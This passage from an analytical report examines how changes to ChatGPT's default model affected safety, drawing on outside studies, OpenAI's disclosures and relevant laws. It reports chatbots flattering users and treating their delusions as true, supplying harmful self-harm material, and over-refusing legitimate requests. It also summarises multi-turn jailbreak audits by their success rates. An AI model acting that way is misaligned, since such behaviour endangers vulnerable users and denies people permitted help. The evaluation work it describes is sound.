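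CCDH blamed a change in training, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). OpenAI had taught earlier models to refuse harmful requests outright, but it trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are as helpful as possible without breaking the safety policy. Such a model will answer part of a borderline question, so a grader who regards any answer as harmful will mark the model down even when it works as intended. Clinicians would have to judge whether the partial answers could help someone hurt themselves in order to separate a policy disagreement from a safety failure.

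Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated CCDH's test on a larger scale and added the next two versions of GPT-5. They put CCDH's 30 basic prompts to each model 100 times through the API, with no system prompt, and had a language model grade the responses. The table shows the share it judged potentially harmful:

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
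| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% |

The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is far too large to be random variation in the responses. But each row is based on only ten different prompts, so the rise could still reflect the particular questions CCDH chose. The researchers also left each model at its default reasoning setting. If GPT-5 reasoned for longer than its successors by default, that could account for part of the difference.

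Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that did better than the GPT models in the same study. Their commercial interest is a good reason to be cautious about Ash's lead. It matters less for the comparison between OpenAI's models, because the researchers had little to gain from making GPT-5.1 look worse than GPT-5.

GPT-5's average of about 20 per cent is well below the 53 per cent that CCDH found. A different grader or a different version of GPT-5 could explain the gap. Stamatis and colleagues also ran two tests with clearly dangerous requests or repeated attempts to get around a refusal, and all three GPT-5 models responded safely nearly every time. A researcher who used only those tests would have found no regression. The models differed on borderline questions, where graders are also most likely to disagree.

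### Delusions and distress

GPT-5 handled delusions better than GPT-4o in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which tested both models in the ChatGPT app and through the API. The researchers wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, grandiose beliefs and pseudo-science. Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants rated every response for four bad behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four good ones, such as disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help.

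In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting by severity. GPT-5 showed only slightly more of the good behaviours, and it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours, but the main results were the same whether either of them or GPT-5 did the grading. The larger limitation is the sample size. There were only 14 conversations per model in each setting, which is enough to see a threefold difference, but a small regression could easily go unnoticed.

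These results don't contradict CCDH's, because a model can be less likely to agree that the user is a prophet and also more likely to answer a question about dieting.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* found that GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis but worse at another part of safety. It tested these two models and a third through the API, using 14 scripted conversations of ten turns, each run five times. A language model scored the responses from 1 to 10. Empathy hardly differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, although many users had complained that the newer models were cold. Crisis recognition scored 8.41 for GPT-4o and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

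The safety score for the advice, however, fell from 9.70 to 9.28 on average and from 9.68 to 7.64 in a conversation about panic attacks. GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give. Whether that harms people depends on the advice and on whether they could have seen a professional.

The study describes GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but in early 2026 their default was GPT-5.2 Instant and then GPT-5.3 Instant. The results are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI's training was changing than of the effects of any actual switch. The same applies to *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which found that the small API model gpt-5-nano gave fewer harmful responses in mental health crises than gpt-4o-mini. About 1.7 per cent of gpt-5-nano's responses on self-harm were still inappropriate or harmful.

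### A Gemini update with opposite effects

For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) were testing Google's Gemini when the company released a new version of Flash, a model it offers to free users. They repeated the whole test through the API, with 60 conversations for each version. In each conversation, another language model tried for up to 20 turns to obtain harmful material, in English or French, and a third model judged whether it had succeeded.

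Attacks succeeded in 58 per cent of conversations with the old version and 62 per cent with the new one, which is no real change. The categories moved a great deal, though:

| Successful attacks | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm by children | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Non-consensual intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

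The new version also offered a crisis service in 9 of the 12 self-harm conversations, up from 2. Attacks succeeded more often in English (up from 57 to 77 per cent) and less often in French (down from 60 to 47 per cent). An overall score would have hidden all these changes, just as average accuracy hides negative flips.

The results in individual rows are less certain than they look. The six cyberbullying conversations, for example, all pursued the same goal, three times in each of two languages. Across all the products tested, 27 per cent of the attacks that the researchers repeated succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

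### The app is not the API

Most outside researchers use the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but Kirgis and colleagues found that API results can be misleading. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and suggested outside help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less, behaving slightly better through the API. A study that used only the API would therefore have found that GPT-5 reduced bad behaviour about sixfold or more, rather than the threefold reduction seen in the app.

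Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) examined the gap more systematically in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the web interface, within seconds of each other and with memory switched off. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so a researcher who tested one model in the app and the other through the API could mistake the gap for a regression.

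Hidden system prompts are an obvious possible cause of the gap. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these prompts to their API requests, and separately varied the reasoning settings. Behaviour changed in some cases, but the gap did not reliably disappear. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the providers' real instructions could still be part of the cause.

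Testing the app creates a different problem, because the provider decides which model answers. Steel and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of conversations with GPT-5.3 through the API but in only 38 per cent of conversations in the ChatGPT app. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference, if any, came from the app's safeguards, because the app mostly answered with a smaller model, GPT-5.3 mini, and sometimes with GPT-5.5.

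The three studies provide no simple way to correct API results to match the app. The app was less accurate than the API in one study and safer in another. In the third, it was safer with the old model but slightly worse with the new one. The surest way to measure how a switch affects users is to test the app before and after it, on the same kind of account. Since August 2026, subscribers have had a different default from free users, so studying free users also requires a free account.

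### Testing a product that keeps changing

OpenAI offers API models whose names end in "latest", such as gpt-5-chat-latest, so that developers can try the model that ChatGPT uses. Each name is an alias that OpenAI can point to a new snapshot at any time. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same alias twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A dated snapshot makes a test repeatable, but it soon differs from the model in the app. Researchers need to test both the alias and a dated snapshot to tell whether a changed result comes from the model or from the test.

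Once OpenAI withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test it again. By the time Kirgis and colleagues published in April 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o and its matching API alias, so no one could repeat their GPT-4o conversations. Saved transcripts partly solve this problem, because other researchers can grade them again, but they can't use them to find out how the old model would have answered a new question. Narayanan and Kapoor could find the flaw in the prime-number test because Chen and colleagues had released their prompts and the models' responses.

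Researchers also have little time to test a default model before the provider replaces it. To stay within the providers' limits, Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, asking a model 10,000 questions five times each would take about six weeks, and ChatGPT's defaults in 2026 lasted seven to thirteen weeks. Using more accounts would speed up the testing, but analysis and publication also take time. By the time Wang and colleagues published their results on GPT-5.3 Instant in September, OpenAI had replaced the default twice more.

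Outside researchers also rarely see the app as a long-term user does. They use new accounts with no history, partly to keep the comparison fair. If someone has confided in ChatGPT for months, the new model may respond differently because of their stored memories and earlier conversations.

### Where outside results and OpenAI's scores differ

OpenAI and outside researchers agree that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o for people prone to delusion or dependence. They also agree that GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor, but not on how much worse. OpenAI found GPT-5.1 Instant slightly worse on mental health in offline tests, while Stamatis and colleagues found that harmful responses about self-harm had more than tripled. Both results could be right, because OpenAI tested the version made for ChatGPT, the researchers tested the API model, and the two tests measured different things.

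Some results appear to conflict because they count different things. In OpenAI's simulated self-harm conversations, 91 per cent of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies passed, while the attacks run by Steel and colleagues succeeded 62 per cent of the time. OpenAI scores each reply, but Steel and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure if the attacker succeeded at any point in up to 20 turns, so even a low failure rate per reply can produce a high failure rate per conversation. Their attacks also covered several subjects besides self-harm. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that either test is wrong.

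Graders can disagree about the same reply because they look for different things. In the August 2026 results for teenagers, OpenAI looked for forbidden content, while Common Sense Media looked for a crisis line. Neither measure is enough alone. In the products Steel and colleagues tested, 49 self-harm conversations included a crisis service, but in three of those the model still supplied the harmful material.

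Safeguards explain less of the disagreement between test results than OpenAI suggested in its reply to CCDH. OpenAI turns off its system-level safeguards for its own offline tests, and it acknowledged that both it and Anthropic relaxed some of these safeguards when they tested each other's models in 2025. Like most outside API studies, those tests mainly measure the model rather than the app. When their results conflict, the likelier causes are differences in the prompts, the graders and the exact version of the model.

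To find out which of these matters most, CCDH could share the responses it called harmful, and OpenAI could run its grader on them. If most passed, the two organisations would disagree about what counts as harm, and clinicians could judge the disputed responses. If most failed, that would show the grader can detect such harm, and OpenAI could add similar prompts to its tests before the next switch.

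## What providers tell users, and what the law requires

Outside researchers usually publish their results after the default has changed again, so on the day of a switch, anyone asking whether the new model is safer has to rely on the provider. OpenAI describes a switch in up to three documents: an announcement on its website, a short entry in the ChatGPT release notes, and a system card. It can also show a message inside ChatGPT.

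### The same switch in different documents

The table compares the gains OpenAI advertised with the losses in its own tests. It includes the November switch, which affected only paying users.

| Switch in 2026 | Gains in the announcement or release note | Losses in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| May: GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer false claims, tighter answers, better understanding of images | Lower scores at launch on gore and sexual content |
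| August: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Fewer factual errors, more focused answers, unlimited text chats for free users | More failures in simulated conversations about self-harm; for Sol, also on gore and sexual content (OpenAI also listed gore as a category where Luna differed from its predecessor, though Luna's score was higher) |
| October: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Interactive answers that start sooner, more resistance to attempts to bypass safety training | For Luna, more failures with teenagers on emotional reliance and sexual content |
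| November: GPT-6.2 | Better at instructions, web searches and images; safer with teenagers | More refusals of legitimate requests, less willingness to depart from default behaviour |

In the release notes for May, August and October, OpenAI mentioned none of these losses and did not refer readers to a system card.

The May announcement focused on accuracy. According to Axios, OpenAI reported 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* also gave science and mathematics test results, including 85.6 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The losses in the May row come from OpenAI's August card, which compares the launch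 version of GPT-5.5 Instant with the model it replaced.

In August, OpenAI published the announcement and the card on the same day. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were about 62 per cent less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68 per cent less common with Sol. In the card, OpenAI also gave results that were not in the announcement, for typical factual conversations and for conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. On those, Sol still cut errors by roughly 60 per cent, but Luna, the model for free users, cut them by only about 30 per cent.

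The announcement describes new protections for teenagers and refers readers to the card for details on safety. Neither the announcement nor the card's introduction mentions that Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The card reports this further down, in a sentence that covers only Sol and first describes it as largely comparable with its predecessor. Luna, the model most of ChatGPT's users were about to get, had a nearly equal drop on the same test, but readers have to work that out from the table.

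OpenAI could fairly reply that it disclosed the regression on the first day and that its live experiment had found no increase in bad responses. But it could have used two sentences in the announcement to report both the regression and the experiment's result.

OpenAI followed the same pattern in October. Its news page summed up GPT-6 in one sentence about faster answers, visual content and interactive experiences. According to The Free Press Journal, the announcement discussed safety but compared GPT-6 with GPT-5.6 Sol and left further details to the system card. But free users were moving from GPT-5.6 Luna, and the sharp fall in Luna's scores with teenagers was in the system card.

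The update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October was even easier to miss. OpenAI included an addendum about it among its safety documents, but on 31 October the ChatGPT release notes had no entry for it, although they listed a larger allowance for Work and Codex twice under the same date. The release note that the news site Mixed criticised must have been in another log, or OpenAI added it later.

Journalists can report what an announcement leaves out only if they read the card. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) and unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reported the gains in November, such as a rise from 62.5 to 78.1 per cent in following difficult instructions. РБК-Україна added that GPT-6.2 still broke the rules for teenagers in 6 to 9 per cent of test conversations, and that all the figures came from OpenAI.

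Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* also covered OpenAI's evaluation report. GPT-6.2 followed legitimate requests to depart from its default behaviour 48.6 per cent of the time, down from 60.6 per cent for GPT-6. For instance, when asked to argue one side of a controversial question, it is more likely to add the other side's arguments. It made about as many errors as GPT-6 Sol on medical, legal and financial questions. The gains with teenagers were large, with compliance on emotional reliance rising from 77.1 to 94.3 per cent. A subscriber who read only the first two articles would have learned of the gains but not that the new model was less flexible.

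### What reaches users directly

OpenAI can contact users directly, and does so about some other changes. In its 2026 release notes, it promised an in-product notice when a new memory system reached an account, and an email to subscribers whose usage allowance was changing. It also gave users a month to save their pictures before it retired the DALL·E GPT, an image generator, and a month to move their data out of its Atlas browser. The notes on the May, August and October switches don't mention any direct message to users, though OpenAI may have sent one.

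The release notes are a poor substitute because they cover everything. In October 2026 they contained 19 announcements, and the one about GPT-6 came between those for audio uploads and a feature that predicts a programmer's next message.

The press can also take days to report a change in the notes. OpenAI's entry on ending automatic switching for free users was dated 11 December 2025. Storyboard18 reported the change on 17 December, citing Gizmodo.

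Alongside its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI published an overview that is closer to a readable safety notice. It has numbered findings in fairly plain language, including comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. The card itself begins with a dated change log, in which OpenAI clarified on 9 September that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. An overview like this for every new default, with the regressions at the top, would help parents and journalists who will never read a full card.

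### The reasoning time that OpenAI cut by mistake

Providers announce a switch of default model, but they may change a setting without announcing it. In January 2026, OpenAI cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time, a change it had meant only for the two lower settings. OpenAI first mentioned the cut in its Model Release Notes on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting.

The note discloses the mistake, gives the dates, and separates the intended cuts from the unintended one. It does not give the length of the reasoning before or after, or the number of people affected. Users also cannot judge the cut by testing another model, because according to OpenAI, thinking times are not comparable across models.

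OpenAI left the deliberate cuts in place, and readers of this log learned of them only because the company had to explain its mistaken change to the Extended setting. If OpenAI had logged them on 10 January, people who used Extended would have known that it meant to change only the other two settings. They could have reported that theirs had changed too, and the mistake might have been fixed sooner.

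The note does not mention safety tests, and outsiders have no safety scores for the Extended setting that could show whether the cut mattered.

### How long the old model stays

OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that models would "generally remain available in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor is released". The table compares that rule with what OpenAI did. For o3 and GPT-4.5, the period runs from the retirement notice rather than a successor's release.

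| Old model | Start of the period | Withdrawal | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 March 2026 | 12 June | 101 days |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 5 May | Early August | Three months |
| o3 | 28 May | 26 August | 90 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May | 26 or 27 June | 30 days |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 6 August | With the switch | None offered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 October | 23 December | 77 days |

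Eight weeks after stating the rule, OpenAI made an exception to it. It announced no sunset period when it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, although this was the switch with the significant self-harm regression. Subscribers who preferred the June version for difficult conversations could not keep using it.

The date for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from press reports. According to unwire.hk, the model would disappear from Work and Codex on the same day as from chat. OpenAI's two logs give withdrawal dates for GPT-4.5 that are a day apart, which hardly matters to most people but is awkward for a business planning around the withdrawal. In February, OpenAI gave GPT-4o users about two weeks' notice, which was shorter than any of the sunset periods it offered here.

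Three months is also short when defaults change so often. A subscriber who kept GPT-5.3 Instant until early August would have had GPT-5.5 Instant for about a day before OpenAI started replacing that too. Only paying users got these periods for GPT-5.3 Instant, o3 and GPT-4.5. Free users, who were the majority, had no time to compare the old and new models on questions that mattered to them.

A long sunset period prolongs access to the old model, which is a risk if that model has a known fault. If the successor has regressed instead, the overlap lets users return to the old model and lets researchers test both versions in the same app.

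### What other companies do

Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released Claude model. The notice mainly helps developers, who need time to adapt their software. In November 2025, it also committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Users cannot talk to a stored model, but Anthropic could bring it back for a comparison. Outsiders who want to repeat their tests of ChatGPT's GPT-4o have no similar assurance that the model will be preserved.

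Google publishes model cards, its equivalent of system cards, but not always on time. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. Google had labelled the release experimental, but that label did little to help people who asked the model about a medicine before the card came out.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps. This practice lets outsiders see a change that no system card would normally cover. It does not reveal retraining, and it would not have helped with the parts of Grok's failure in July 2025 that Musk blamed on the underlying model.

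### What the law requires after a switch

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. They can put all of this in a system card.

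The Act does not define "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether a snapshot retuned for chat counts. OpenAI described August's Sol as distinct from July's and gave it a separate card, which suggests that it counts. But OpenAI also found that the two versions had similar capabilities, and the Act is mainly about capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Luna is a small model, so training it may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the Act would not require a report on the model that most ChatGPT users get, however much OpenAI changed it.

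This uncertainty made little difference to the August switch, because OpenAI published a card that day anyway. It would have mattered more for the October 2025 update, whose card came 24 days later, if the Act had applied then.

The Act would not require OpenAI to publish a regression like Sol's, even for a substantial modification. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Bad responses to many suicidal users in separate conversations do not fit that definition. OpenAI could probably have left the self-harm scores out of its card and still complied.

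New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, including the focus on catastrophic harm. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, while California generally allows 15 days, and neither deadline applies to notifying users.

Under the EU AI Act, a chat-tuned snapshot probably doesn't count as a new model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life cycle, which begins with the large initial training run. The provider must still keep its technical documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, the provider must also continue to assess and reduce them.

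The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must update the report if a change seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must finish updating the report before they release the changed model.

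A rise in bad responses about self-harm fits EU law somewhat better than Californian law, because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and considers how many people a model reaches. But self-harm is not among the four risks the Code specifically names, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Whether such a rise requires a new report therefore depends largely on the company's own analysis. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

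None of these laws requires a provider to tell users that their default model has changed. The EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require them to say which model is answering.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, deals with suicide more directly. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Lawyers may dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. If it is, the yearly total could cover four or five default models and would not show which had stopped mentioning a crisis line.

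An older EU consumer law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, comes closer to a duty to notify. It covers digital services provided in exchange for money or, in many cases, personal data. A company that changes such a service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity with the contract must clearly inform its customers. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for them, the company must tell them in advance and let them end the contract. Customers lose the right to end the contract if they can keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

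If this rule applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have a reason to offer everyone a sunset period. But a court might not treat a new default model as this kind of change, especially if the model were better on average. The right to end the contract would also add little for free users, who can already stop using ChatGPT whenever they like.

### The costs of fuller notice

Warning users can do harm. If OpenAI had told all its users in August that the new model handled self-harm worse in simulations, some people who confided in ChatGPT might have stopped without finding anyone else to talk to. The warning might also have misled users, given the result of the live experiment. OpenAI could reduce this risk by warning people who can help. In October, for example, it could have told parents who use its parental controls that the new free model had scored worse with teenagers on emotional reliance,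 and explained which signs of dependence to look for.

Axios pointed out that users may trust a more accurate model more, even though it still gets things wrong. An announcement that reports only the drop in errors may encourage this, so OpenAI should also tell users how often the model still makes them.

Users would soon start ignoring frequent messages. A free user who got one for every new default and every announced update to it would have seen at least ten between January and October 2026. The Decoder observed that users had largely ignored ChatGPT's menu of models, and most Claude Code users stayed on the lower reasoning setting after Anthropic added notices about it. OpenAI could reserve in-app messages for statistically significant losses in safety and list other changes on a page that users can check.

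Notices can also help attackers by showing them where a model is weak. A plain-language summary would add little to this risk, because the scores are already in the system cards, which determined attackers are more likely to read than parents are. Examples of successful prompts, or of material that a filter misses, would help attackers much more, but OpenAI can leave them out. SB 53 allows developers to withhold details from their reports to protect public safety or cybersecurity. The risk is even smaller for notices about emotional reliance, because the person at risk is the user.

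A duty to announce regressions could also penalise the companies that test most carefully. OpenAI knew about Sol's regression because it had built a demanding simulation, and outsiders know because it published the result. A competitor without such a test would have nothing to announce and might look safer. Regulators could instead require every large provider to publish the same set of scores at each switch, whether they rose or fell. The test conversations would have to change regularly, or companies would train their models to pass them.
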